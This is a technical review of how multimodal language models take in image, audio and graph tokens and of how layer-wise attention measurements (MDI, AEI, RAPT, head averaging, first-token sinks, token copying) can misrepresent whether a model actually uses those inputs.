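# Layer-wise attention to image, audio and graph tokens in language models: what it shows about their use

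## How non-text tokens enter a language model and what an attention weight is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many current models also accept pictures, recorded sound, graphs (networks of nodes joined by links) or series of measurements. The usual design converts such an input into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), called inserted tokens here, and places them among the vectors for the words. The model then runs words and inserted tokens through the same layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information from one position to another.

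Researchers can read attention weights while the model runs. They commonly add up the weights that fall on the inserted tokens in each layer and infer from the total how much the model uses the picture or the graph. How far that inference holds depends on what a weight is and on what "uses" means. Some models instead bring in the non-text input through separate cross-attention layers rather than in the word sequence. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) describe this alternative for audio in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*.

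### From a photograph to vectors in the prompt

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many attention studies use, consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Together they process an image and a question about it, such as a photograph of a bowl of bananas on a kitchen table and the question "What colour are the bananas?"

The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, and returns one vector for each of the 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of banana skin may also carry information about the bowl.

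These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, so the projector converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single learned matrix as the projector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector in one version of LLaVA-1.5 turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the language model's word vectors.

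The written prompt contains a placeholder for the image. The software looks up a vector for each word and replaces the placeholder with the 576 projected vectors. The language model then receives a single sequence containing the system instructions, the image tokens and the question, in that order.

Other models differ mostly in how many tokens they use for an image. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) keeps all 729 patches of a 384-pixel image. Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), and Gemma 4 uses limits between 70 and 1,120 tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for sound. An encoder processes the recording in 40-millisecond chunks, and the language model receives the continuous vectors without first rounding them to a fixed set of codes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*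 (2025) describes a model that receives image tokens at the input and also adds features from several depths of the image encoder to later layers of the language model. This makes layer-wise measurements harder to interpret, because some image information enters after processing has begun.

### From a citation network to vectors in the prompt

A graph has no natural left-to-right order, so someone has to choose one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLaGA*, do it with a tree. Suppose the nodes are research papers and the links are citations, and the task is to classify paper A. Its neighbours are B, C and D. B has the neighbours A and G, C has only A, and D has A, E and F. With room for three neighbours at each step, the tree read from top to bottom gives thirteen places:

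A, B, C, D, A, G, blank, A, blank, blank, A, E, F.

The blanks keep the tree's shape fixed. The fifth to seventh places always hold the neighbours of whatever is in second place, so position alone encodes which papers are linked. A text encoder turns each paper's text into a vector (zeros for a blank), and the method appends a second set of numbers that marks the place in the tree. A projector maps each result to the length of a word vector, and the projected vectors replace the placeholder in a prompt that asks for the paper's category. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained only the projector and sampled ten neighbours at each of two steps, which makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 places.

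Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, found the same sequence of stages in six such systems, which differ in their encoders and number of tokens. TEA-GLM, the system in *LLMs as Zero-shot Graph Learners* (2024), uses one linear layer to compress a node into a fixed number of vectors. Beladev, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *TemporalGraphLLM*, use two slots, one for each end of a link. They also describe the substitution most explicitly. Immediately before the first layer, the software overwrites the placeholders' vectors with the projected ones and leaves the position numbers unchanged.

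### Why the vectors match no word

A model's vocabulary is a table with one vector for each word or word fragment, and a word token always enters the model as one of the table's rows. The projector outputs vectors in the same space, but they need not match any row. Ordinary training doesn't push them toward rows, because the training objective penalizes only errors in the text the model should produce.

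Measurements partly support this. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a LLaVA-style model and looked up the vocabulary entries closest to each image token. They found strings such as "_status" that had no relation to the patch. Even the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, attached an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02 at the input and 0.91 by layer 77.

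Image tokens can already carry meaning when they enter the model. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the vectors that words in full sentences acquire partway through a model. Averaged over 15 models, 68% of image tokens had a fitting neighbour among these vectors, against 32% in the vocabulary table. Image tokens at the input resembled words from the middle layers more than words at the input.

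In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the table itself, having recovered many object names from it. Their test was easier to pass, though, because it counted a success if the right name was among the top five matches of any token in the image. The language model also matters. In Krojer and colleagues' controlled comparison, the table gave fitting words for fewer than 20% of tokens in models built on Qwen2 and for 34–62% in those built on OLMo. Kim and colleagues used a Qwen model. An inserted token is therefore practically never a word, but how close it is to a fitting one varies.

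### What happens in a layer

The model keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each position in the sequence. This vector starts as the word vector or the inserted token. In each layer, the attention step adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on that position alone. The running sum is called the residual stream.

Several attention heads work side by side in each layer. Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes in sound, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, which makes 1,024 separate sets of weights for every reading position. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of the reading position and the key of another position determine how much weight the other position gets; the value determines what it passes on. For reading position $i$ and another position $j$, the score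 is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 4 lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.11, even though the first token's score is still 2. A low weight on an image token can therefore mean that another token in the prompt scored high.

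The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The mask prevents the model from using later text while it learns to predict that text. It also means that when the image comes before the question, as in LLaVA, the image tokens cannot attend to the question, so their hidden states are the same in every layer whether the user asks about the bananas or the table. Some designs loosen the mask. Kim and colleagues let image tokens attend to one another in both directions, and *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model in which image tokens can also attend to the prompt that follows them.

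What the head contributes at position $i$ is a weighted sum. In the notation of Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ combines the matrix that produces the value with the one that maps the head's result back into the residual stream. Each term is the product of the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the transformed vector $x_j W_{OV}$, but charts of attention weights show only the first factor. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a transformed vector of length 0.2 adds a vector of length 0.1, while a token with a weight of only 0.05 and a transformed vector of length 6 adds one of length 0.3. The contributions can also point in different directions and partly cancel, and later layers may not use the sum. Kang and colleagues found image tokens that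 had high weights but that the model did not need, an example of the attention sink.

Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. By layer 20, earlier layers have added to the hidden state at a banana patch, so a weight on that position applies to everything accumulated there, not just the projected patch. The hidden states of the question's words have changed in the same way and may by then carry information from the image.

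What the weights show also depends on the reading position. The model processes all prompt positions in parallel and stores their keys and values. The final hidden state at the last prompt token yields the first word of the answer. To generate each further word, the model computes one new position and compares its query with the stored keys of the image tokens and of the words already produced. Weights measured at the last prompt token therefore directly affect the first word of the answer, but a long description involves hundreds of later positions, each dividing the same total weight of 1 among more text tokens.

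Some layers in some models have no such weights to measure. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention, which has no softmax, and every fourth layer uses full attention.

### Four claims about use

When someone writes that a model "uses" an image, the statement may rest on any of four claims:

1. The inserted tokens contain the information. A small classifier trained on the vectors can test this without running the language model at all.
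2. The model attends to the tokens. The weights show it directly.
3. The output depends, in ordinary operation, on the information the tokens carry. To test this, a researcher changes the information, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and checks whether the output changes.
4. The model could not produce the output without the tokens. The test is to take them away.

"Use" should mean that the model's output depends on the tokens in ordinary operation. In the banana example, the model might answer "yellow" while a classifier finds the colour in the image tokens and the last prompt token puts a good deal of weight on the banana patches. Recolouring the fruit green in the photograph tests whether the answer depends on the image. If the answer is still "yellow", the information was present and the model attended to the patches that held it, but the answer came from what the model had learned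 about bananas from text. If the answer changes to "green", the model was using the image. Even then, it might well say "yellow" with no photograph, in which case the original answer did not require one.

A model can also use the image while giving it little attention weight at the moment of answering. The word "bananas" in the question comes after the image and may have picked up the colour some layers earlier. If so, the last position can get the colour from that word, by the text-mediated route.

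GraphGPT is a real example of a model that attends to graph tokens without depending on them as expected. Zhang and colleagues rewired the links in a citation network of medical papers, choosing the changes to do the most damage. A conventional graph network's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 23.6%. GraphGPT, which receives graph tokens together with the text of the paper in question, went from 80.7% to 80.5%. On another citation network, the same researchers had found that GraphGPT gave its graph tokens appreciable attention in early, middle and late layers. Its answers evidently came mainly from the paper's text. LLaGA, which doesn't receive that text, dropped from 92.1% to 60.3%.

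Lee and colleagues' experiments show the difference between a model needing an image to answer correctly and its output depending on the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about images, their model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, where guessing would give 12.2%. Many of the correct answers therefore did not require the image, though the model may still have used it on those questions when it was there. On a test of which surface in a picture reflects more light, adding the image lowered accuracy by 14.1 points, so the output depended on the image there too.

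Removing tokens is an imprecise test because it also shortens the sequence and may produce a kind of prompt that was absent from the model's training. For audio, Glazer and colleagues replaced the recording with silence of the same duration, which removes the sound but still fills its place in the sequence.

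## Measuring attention to inserted tokens at each layer

The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested it on prompts that averaged 650 tokens. For a prompt of that length, the model computes 32 × 32 × 650 × 650 attention weights, or about 430 million. The usual chart of attention by depth reduces these to 32 points, one per layer. To make it, a researcher chooses which positions to measure attention from, sorts the input tokens into groups, adds up each group's weights, and averages over heads, generated words and examples. These choices differ between published studies, and some of the differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion.

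### Recording the weights

For speed, most software computes attention with fused GPU kernels such as FlashAttention, which never store the full matrix of attention weights for each head. To measure those weights, a researcher has to switch to the slower "eager" implementation, which does store the matrix.

In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the procedure for models that take text, sound and images. At each generated word, they average the attention weights over the heads of a layer, rescale the result so that the weights on the input tokens sum to 1, and add up the weights on text, audio and image tokens separately. They then average these sums over the generated words, which gives three numbers per layer for each example.

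The attention matrices take a lot of memory because their size grows with the square of the sequence length. A single pass over a video example needed on the order of 100 gigabytes, so Mukherjee and colleagues left video tokens out. The measurement also requires knowing which positions hold which input, and only four of the ten open models they tested allowed the full measurement. In VITA-1.5, for example, the code inserts the media vectors into the sequence before the language model proper starts, without recording their positions. For Gemma 4 E4B, the search for image positions ran but gave an attention share of about zero, which could be misread as evidence that the model ignores images. The researchers attributed this result to a mismatch between their search and the model's token format.

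The prompt asked the models to describe the sound and the image, so the attention figures come from descriptions. The accuracy figures in the same paper come from answers to the benchmark's questions.

### Attention shares and per-token ratios

Write $\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$ for the weight that reading position $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. With $H$ heads in the layer, the attention share of a group of tokens $G$ is

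$$S_G^{(\ell)}(i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in G}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

*Buried in Textual Debt* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for image tokens and then combines the results from all text positions. Dividing the share by the number of tokens in the group, $|G|$, gives per-token attention.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, built two indices on these quantities. Let $T$ be the text tokens and $O$ the inserted tokens, and let $A_T$ and $A_O$ be the total attention each group receives from the generated words. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the ratio of the two per-token figures:

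$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides text's share of the attention, $P$, by text's share of the input tokens, $Q$:

$$\text{AEI} = \frac{P}{Q}, \qquad P = \frac{A_T}{A_T+A_O}, \qquad Q = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|O|}$$

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) instead compares each group with the whole input. Its relative attention per token (RAPT) is

$$\text{RAPT}_G = \frac{A_G/|G|}{(A_T+A_O)/(|T|+|O|)}$$

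so a RAPT of 0.6 means that a token in the group gets 60% of what the average input token gets. Rearranging the fractions shows that the RAPT of text is the same number as AEI, and that MDI is the RAPT of text divided by the RAPT of the inserted tokens. The "image attention ratio" of Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, is the RAPT of image tokens under another name.

MDI and AEI are also tied to each other. Text makes up a fraction $Q$ of the tokens and gets a fraction $P$ of the attention; the inserted tokens have the remaining $1-Q$ and $1-P$. Hence

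$$\text{MDI} = \frac{P/Q}{(1-P)/(1-Q)} = \frac{P}{Q}\cdot\frac{1-Q}{1-P}$$

Since $P = Q\cdot\text{AEI}$, this becomes

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{\text{AEI}\,(1-Q)}{1-Q\cdot\text{AEI}}$$

So for a fixed mix of tokens, each index can be calculated from the other. AEI cannot exceed $1/Q$, but MDI has no upper limit.

Suppose a prompt has 10 text tokens and 90 image tokens, and each group receives half the attention. A text token gets 0.05 on average and an image token about 0.0056, so MDI is 9. Text is 10% of the input and gets 50% of the attention, so AEI is 5. The formula also gives an MDI of 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 9. The image gets half the total attention but looks badly neglected when measured by MDI or AEI. If text's share of attention rose to 90%, AEI would go from 5 to 9 and MDI from 9 to 81, so the same change would look much larger on a chart of MDI.

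Wu and colleagues measured something close to this in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the MDI was 33.1 and image tokens received 54.4% of the attention on the input. Both figures describe the attention correctly. The share is more relevant to how much of a head's weighted sum could come from the whole picture. The MDI is a per-token figure, so it describes the average patch, which in many photographs shows a wall or table top irrelevant to the question.

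The order of averaging also affects the result. Wu and colleagues calculate MDI from per-token attention averaged over examples, but AEI from average attention shares and average token counts. The first method gives short prompts more weight. For example, if text gets half the attention in two prompts, one with 50 text tokens and one with 200, per-token attention is 0.01 in the first and 0.0025 in the second, which averages to 0.00625. Dividing the average share by the average token count gives 0.004.

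The formula linking the two indices therefore fails on the published numbers. For the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the formula gives an MDI of about 25 from the AEI of 14.24, but the published MDI is 33. In the first two layers of Qwen2-Audio, the order affects the conclusion. The published MDI is 1.02, meaning text and audio tokens get nearly the same attention on average. The paper's average shares and token counts for the same layers give an MDI of 1.61, meaning a text token gets 61% more attention than an audio token.

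### Which position to read from

Bi and colleagues avoided averaging over words by using counting questions whose answer is a single digit from 1 to 7. They measured the attention weights only for that digit, so none of the attention goes to earlier words of the answer. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens the model generated, which for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 208 per image question. The first token contributes less than half a percent of that average, and most of the rest may be connecting prose that doesn't depend on the image.

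With long answers, a researcher also has to decide whether to include attention to the answer's earlier words in the total. Suppose a position late in the answer gives 60% of its attention to those words, 30% to the text of the prompt and 10% to the image. The image's share is 10% by Huang and colleagues' formula. Wu and colleagues, like Mukherjee and colleagues, rescale over the input tokens alone, which makes it 25%.

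Huang and colleagues kept all the text in the total because they were studying agents whose accumulated reasoning draws attention away from the image. When they pruned old reasoning from the context, the image's share of attention, averaged over ten runs, rose in nearly every layer. Some of that rise follows from the softmax itself, which gives the image more weight whenever competing tokens are removed.

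Peng and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the question. They compared a prompt that asks for a direct answer with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, on 1,450 questions about text in photographs. Their main measure is the average attention on image tokens in the region that holds the answer, divided by the average over all image tokens. This ratio was lower with the reasoning prompt. The model has not yet written any reasoning at the last question token, so the result shows that the instruction to reason changes where the model attends. This is a narrower finding than the paper's description of attention drifting away during reasoning. The ratio also doesn't measure the total attention on the image, so a head that puts 1% of its attention there can score as high as one that puts 90%.

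In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) report attention separately for each generated word. In their published example, a model reads a chest X-ray and clinical notes. The weights on the image stayed about the same for the words "yes", "condition" and "is", while the weights on the notes changed from word to word. Averaging over the words would have hidden this difference. They take the stability as a sign that the image has little influence, but that doesn't follow, because a steady weight can also be high.

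The reading position may also help explain why two papers disagree about how the RAPT of image tokens changes with depth. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that it rises during the computation of a single token. Wu and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over whole answers, imply that it falls from 0.98 in the first two layers to 0.56 in the last two. The studies also differ in other ways that could explain the disagreement.

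### Which layers to report

Wu and colleagues report three bands of layers: the first two, the middle two and the last two. In a 32-layer model, that leaves 26 layers unreported, so the results would not show a peak between the bands.

Two studies give reasons for preferring the middle layers. *VIGOR* (2026) scores how well attention maps pick out the visual evidence for an answer. Averaged over its models, the score is low in early layers, peaks at middle-to-late depth and drops sharply near the end, where the maps become sparse or incomplete. Measuring only the last layer would therefore probably underrate the models. *RECAP* (2026) profiled three models and found that, up to about the fourth layer, the share of attention on the image was nearly the same for all text tokens. In the last few layers, the share was noisy and depended heavily on which word came next. *RECAP* therefore averages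 over a band of middle layers, and its results are more sensitive to the choice of range when all layers are included in the average.

Measuring only a middle band of layers can also miss changes in other layers. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) plots image RAPT for every layer at successive stages of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Image RAPT increased most in the deep layers.

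The layers in a reported result are sometimes the image encoder's rather than the language model's. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B to name objects, some of which did not belong in the scene. They report that attention to the object peaks between layers 7 and 15. According to their appendix, they averaged the language model's attention over all its layers, then used the result to weight a set of attention maps from each layer of the image encoder. The layers on their charts are therefore the encoder's, and the peak is not comparable with a peak at the same depth in the language model.

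### Keeping or removing the first token

Many models start every sequence with a beginning-of-sequence token, which carries no content but often receives a large share of the attention. This makes it a common example of an attention sink. If a researcher counts it as text, it can explain most of the apparent preference for text.

Suppose again that there are 90 image tokens and 10 text tokens, one of which is the beginning-of-sequence token. That token gets 60% of the attention, the other nine text tokens together get 10%, and the image tokens together get 30%.

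| Treatment of the first token | Text share | Image share | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and counted as text | 0.70 | 0.30 | 21 |
| Set to zero | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Set to zero, remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.3 |

Merlo and colleagues set the weight on this token to zero and rescale. Restrepo and colleagues also set it to zero but do not mention rescaling. Wu and colleagues' published algorithm has no step for removing the token. Rescaling does not affect a ratio such as MDI within a single row of weights, but it greatly changes the attention share. In the example, it raises the image's share from a minority to three quarters.

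The result also depends on whether the rescaling comes before or after averaging over heads. Suppose one head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the image, and another gives nothing to the first token, 20% to the image and 80% to other text. Averaging the heads first and then rescaling, as Merlo and colleagues do, puts the image's share at 27%. Rescaling each head first puts it at 60%, because the 10% left in the first head then counts as much as the full 100% in the second. Averaging first seems preferable, since it keeps the proportions in which the weights enter the layer's sums.

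### What an average over heads conceals

Averaging attention across a layer's heads can hide the heads that specialize in the image. If two of a layer's 32 heads each put 90% of their attention on the image and the other 30 each put 5%, the average is about 10%. A layer in which every head puts 10% on the image would have nearly the same average, although none of its heads specialize in the image. If the two specialized heads halved their attention to the image, the average would fall by less than three percentage points.

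*RECAP* rejects taking the maximum over heads because the result then depends on whichever head saturates, and in practice this is a small set of heads that changes from one generated answer to the next. The maximum can also reverse the ranking of tokens given by the mean. If four heads each give a patch 0.02, and one of them gives another patch 0.06 while the rest give it nothing, the first patch ranks higher on the mean (0.02 against 0.015) and the second on the maximum. In an image encoder example from *Pyramid Token Pruning for High-Resolution Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a walnut at the bottom left of a picture stands out in the mean over heads and almost disappears in the maximum. Yet when the same method combines attention from the words of an instruction, the maximum works better than the mean, with an overall score of 86.5 against 84.7. Most words in an instruction are irrelevant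 to any given object, and the mean dilutes the few that matter.

Averaging over heads also hides how focused each head is. If one head puts all its image attention on the bananas and another puts all of it on the bowl, the entropy, the standard measure of spread, is zero for each head but one bit for their average. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) computes entropy from a matrix averaged over heads and examples, so a high value could come from unfocused heads or from focused heads that attend to different parts of the image.

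Studies that measure each attention head separately find that heads differ. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that relatively few heads pay much attention to the image. For each of 1,000 image-text pairs, its method discards heads whose share of attention to the image is below a threshold, then picks the ten whose attention is most spatially concentrated. The same three heads were picked most often even when the number picked per pair was changed from ten.

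Peng and colleagues measured how much attention five models gave to the image and how widely that attention was spread. The two measures had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, so greater attention was usually spread more widely. Choosing heads only by how much attention they give the image therefore risks selecting ones that spread it across the whole image. Heads with high but concentrated image attention put relatively more weight on the region relevant to the question than the layer average did.

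Bi and colleagues examined nine models from the LLaVA family, built on several language models. Heads with high image attention clustered in particular layers, mostly early and middle ones. Which heads these were depended on both the model and the question. The patterns correlated above 0.8 between variants of the same base model and below 0.1 between models from different families. Some heads, such as head 12 in layer 30, gave the image little attention when the question asked about "objects" but much more when it named the object to count. A list of "visual heads" from one model and one kind of question may therefore be of little use for other model families or kinds of question.

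High attention doesn't prove that a head contributes to the answer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests this with head attribution, which switches off combinations of heads to estimate each one's effect on the output. In a simpler test, Bi and colleagues scored heads by how much attention they give the image, how concentrated that attention is, and which layer they are in. They ranked the heads by this score, then masked 20 of the roughly 340 heads in the first third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers.

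Masking the 20 top-ranked heads in the first third of the layers lowered accuracy by 21 to 28 points on three image benchmarks, while masking 20 random heads from the same layers lowered it by 3 to 4. Masking the top 20 lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the middle third and by 5 to 7 in the last third. A second table in the paper gives slightly different numbers for the early heads but the same contrast. So performance depends a good deal on a small group of early-layer heads that averaging across heads would hide.

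Masking a head also stops whatever it does with text, so the test can't show that these heads matter only because they read the image. Results on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, suggest that masking disrupts both image reading and text processing. With the top 20 early heads masked, accuracy fell from 85.5% to about 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing without the image. With the top 50 masked, it fell to about 16%. A model that only couldn't use the image would still be right about half the time, so this one had probably stopped giving usable answers.

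## How the number of inserted tokens changes the measurements

When text and image conflict, vision-language models often give the answer that matches the text. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) showed this in ten models by adding varied text, some of it misleading, to four visual tasks. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues) found the same bias in audio models. Researchers call this bias text dominance, and both studies infer it from the models' answers.

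Wu and colleagues instead look for text dominance in the attention weights. They claim that models depend heavily on text and underuse other inputs. Their main evidence is that the average text token gets far more attention than the average inserted token. But a picture may take up thousands of tokens and a question only a few dozen, and this difference alone could produce such a gap. Their own figures and experiments help show how much of the gap comes from the number of tokens.

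### Five kinds of input

Wu and colleagues calculated MDI and AEI for ten model-benchmark pairs, covering images, video, audio, time series and graphs. In the last two layers, MDI was 33.10 for images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 157.53 for video in VideoLLaMA3-7B. It was much lower for time series in ChatTS-14B (3.52) and for audio in Qwen2-Audio-7B (1.16). In GraphGPT-7B it was 0.20, so a graph token got five times as much attention as a text token.

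MDI often rises with depth. An earlier, August 2025 version of the paper gives 1.58 for the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10.23 for the middle two and 17.37 for the last two. The pattern is different for audio in Qwen2-Audio, where MDI starts at 1.02 and ends at 1.16, and the earlier version gives 3.24 for the middle layers.

The index is the product of two factors, one for attention and one for the number of tokens:

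$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T}{A_O}\times\frac{|O|}{|T|}$$

In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image gets 54.4% of the attention on the input and the text gets 45.6%. The average prompt has about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens. The ratio of text attention to image attention is 0.456/0.544 = 0.84, and the ratio of image tokens to text tokens is 3,584/119 = 30.1. Multiplying them gives an MDI of about 25. The apparent dominance of text comes entirely from the token ratio, since the image as a whole gets more attention than the text. An appendix to the paper has another case where the image share is 54% but the MDI is only 2.3, which requires fewer than three image tokens per text token.

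AEI is 0.456/(119/3,703) = 14.2, which matches the published value. The published MDI is 33 instead of 25 because it is the mean of the MDIs for individual prompts, whereas 25 is calculated from the average token counts and attention shares. If half the prompts had 60 text tokens and half had 178, the same attention shares would give MDIs of 50 and 17, which average about 33.

Kimi-VL's published late-layer MDI of 28.39 looks like it has a misplaced decimal point, since the shares and token counts in the appendix give about 2.8. The order of averaging can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference.

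The August 2025 version also swaps the early-layer and late-layer AEI values for Qwen2.5-VL, which affected its conclusions. It reports that AEI falls from 14.24 in the early layers to 1.42 in the late ones while MDI rises, and infers a trade-off between textual control and efficient attention. But all layers of a model process the same mix of tokens, and for a fixed mix the two indices rise and fall together. The attention shares show that 14.24 belongs to the late layers.

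GraphGPT's low MDI is also easy to misread. Together with its AEI of 0.90, it implies that graph tokens make up about 3% of the input and get roughly an eighth of the attention. Of the models compared, GraphGPT gives graph tokens the most attention relative to text tokens, yet its accuracy hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues rewired the citation links those tokens were supposed to convey.

Time series raise another problem, because the model may need the text to interpret the inserted tokens. A system like ChatTS converts a series of measurements, such as hourly temperatures, into vectors. Wu and colleagues note that the prompt often states in words the normalization factors, which relate the rescaled values to the original ones. The model then has to combine the shape of the curve from the inserted tokens with the scale from the text to report that the temperature peaked at 31 degrees.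 Some of the attention that counts towards text dominance is therefore part of using the series.

### Copying the inserted tokens

To see how the number of tokens affects MDI, Wu and colleagues repeated the inserted tokens 5 and 10 times, which makes the input longer without adding content. MDI in the last layers rose for all three kinds of input:

| Input and model | MDI without copying | MDI with tokens repeated 10 times | Increase |
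|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 8.70 | 7.5-fold |
| Time series, ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 16.25 | 4.6-fold |
| Graph, GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 1.35 | 6.8-fold |

They conclude that the balance of attention depends on the number of tokens and how much information each one carries, rather than on a fixed preference left over from training. They call the mechanism attention dilution, meaning that redundant tokens spread the attention on the inserted input more thinly. The August 2025 version also took the audio and time-series results as evidence that text-centred tasks favour text. The copying experiment can't show that because it did not vary the task.

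Dilution of this kind is harder to get from a softmax than it sounds. Consider one attention head at one reading position, and assume that every copy has the same score as the original. Let $E_T$ be the sum of $\exp(s)$ over the text tokens and $E_O$ the sum over the inserted tokens. The softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{E_T/|T|}{E_O/|O|}$$

With $n$ copies, $E_O$ and $|O|$ both become $n$ times as large, so MDI stays the same. The inserted tokens' share of the attention rises from $E_O/(E_T+E_O)$ to $nE_O/(E_T+nE_O)$.

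Averaging over heads changes this. Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and 100 audio tokens, and a layer has two heads. One puts 99% of its attention on text and the other puts 99% on audio. Repeating the audio 10 times gives:

| | Text share before | Text share after | MDI before | MDI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-reading head | 99% | 90.8% | 99 | 99 |
| Audio-reading head | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
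| Average of the two | 50% | 45.5% | 1.0 | 8.3 |

The audio-reading head already gives almost all its attention to the audio, so it can add very little. The text-reading head's attention to the audio rises about ninefold, but only to 9%. The layer's average shares therefore barely change. Because there are 10 times as many audio tokens, the layer's MDI rises more than eightfold, even though MDI stays constant in each head.

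If attention scores stay the same, replacing each inserted token with $n$ copies can raise the averaged MDI at most $n$-fold. The token factor in MDI rises exactly $n$-fold, and the attention factor cannot rise because copying never lowers the inserted tokens' share of attention in any head. The increase is close to $n$-fold when heads specialize strongly, and there is no increase when all heads divide their attention in the same way. Averaging over reading positions has the same effect as averaging over heads. These results are calculated from the definitions, not measured on these models.

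The calculation depends on heads that specialize, such as those Bi and colleagues found. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) traced one randomly chosen prompt with worked examples and found that only a small subset of heads attended to the examples, and that attention to their images was even sparser than attention to their text. If the first token of the sequence is classed as text, heads that put most of their weight on it also count as text-reading heads here.

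When the number of inserted tokens rises tenfold, every MDI increase in the table is within the limit of 10. With 5 copies of the audio, however, MDI rises 5.8-fold, which exceeds the limit of 5. Taken at face value, this means that averaging does not explain the whole increase and the scores must also have changed. Such a change would be unsurprising, because each copy has a different position number, later copies can attend to earlier ones, and repeated recordings are probably rare in training.

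The baseline may also be wrong, because the late-layer audio figure without copying is based on 80 audio tokens, when about 123 would be expected. Using 123 would raise the starting MDI to about 1.8 and reduce the increase at 5 copies to about 3.8-fold. Averaging could then explain the whole increase, though only measuring heads separately could show whether it does.

### Does dilution hurt accuracy?

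Research on long texts uses "attention dilution" in a different sense. *LaPA²* (2025) defines it as the fall in total attention on a fixed group of tokens as the sequence gets longer. If all scores come from the same distribution, a group of 20 tokens gets on average 20% of the attention in a sequence of 100 tokens and 2% in a sequence of 1,000. By this definition, copying the audio dilutes attention to the text.

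*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to this second kind of dilution. One remedy it tests is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, which keeps the highest scores distinct from the rest.

However, dilution does not necessarily change a layer's output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that the value matrix can map irrelevant tokens to zero. These tokens then take up attention weight but add nothing to the weighted sum, and normalization can restore the sum's magnitude.

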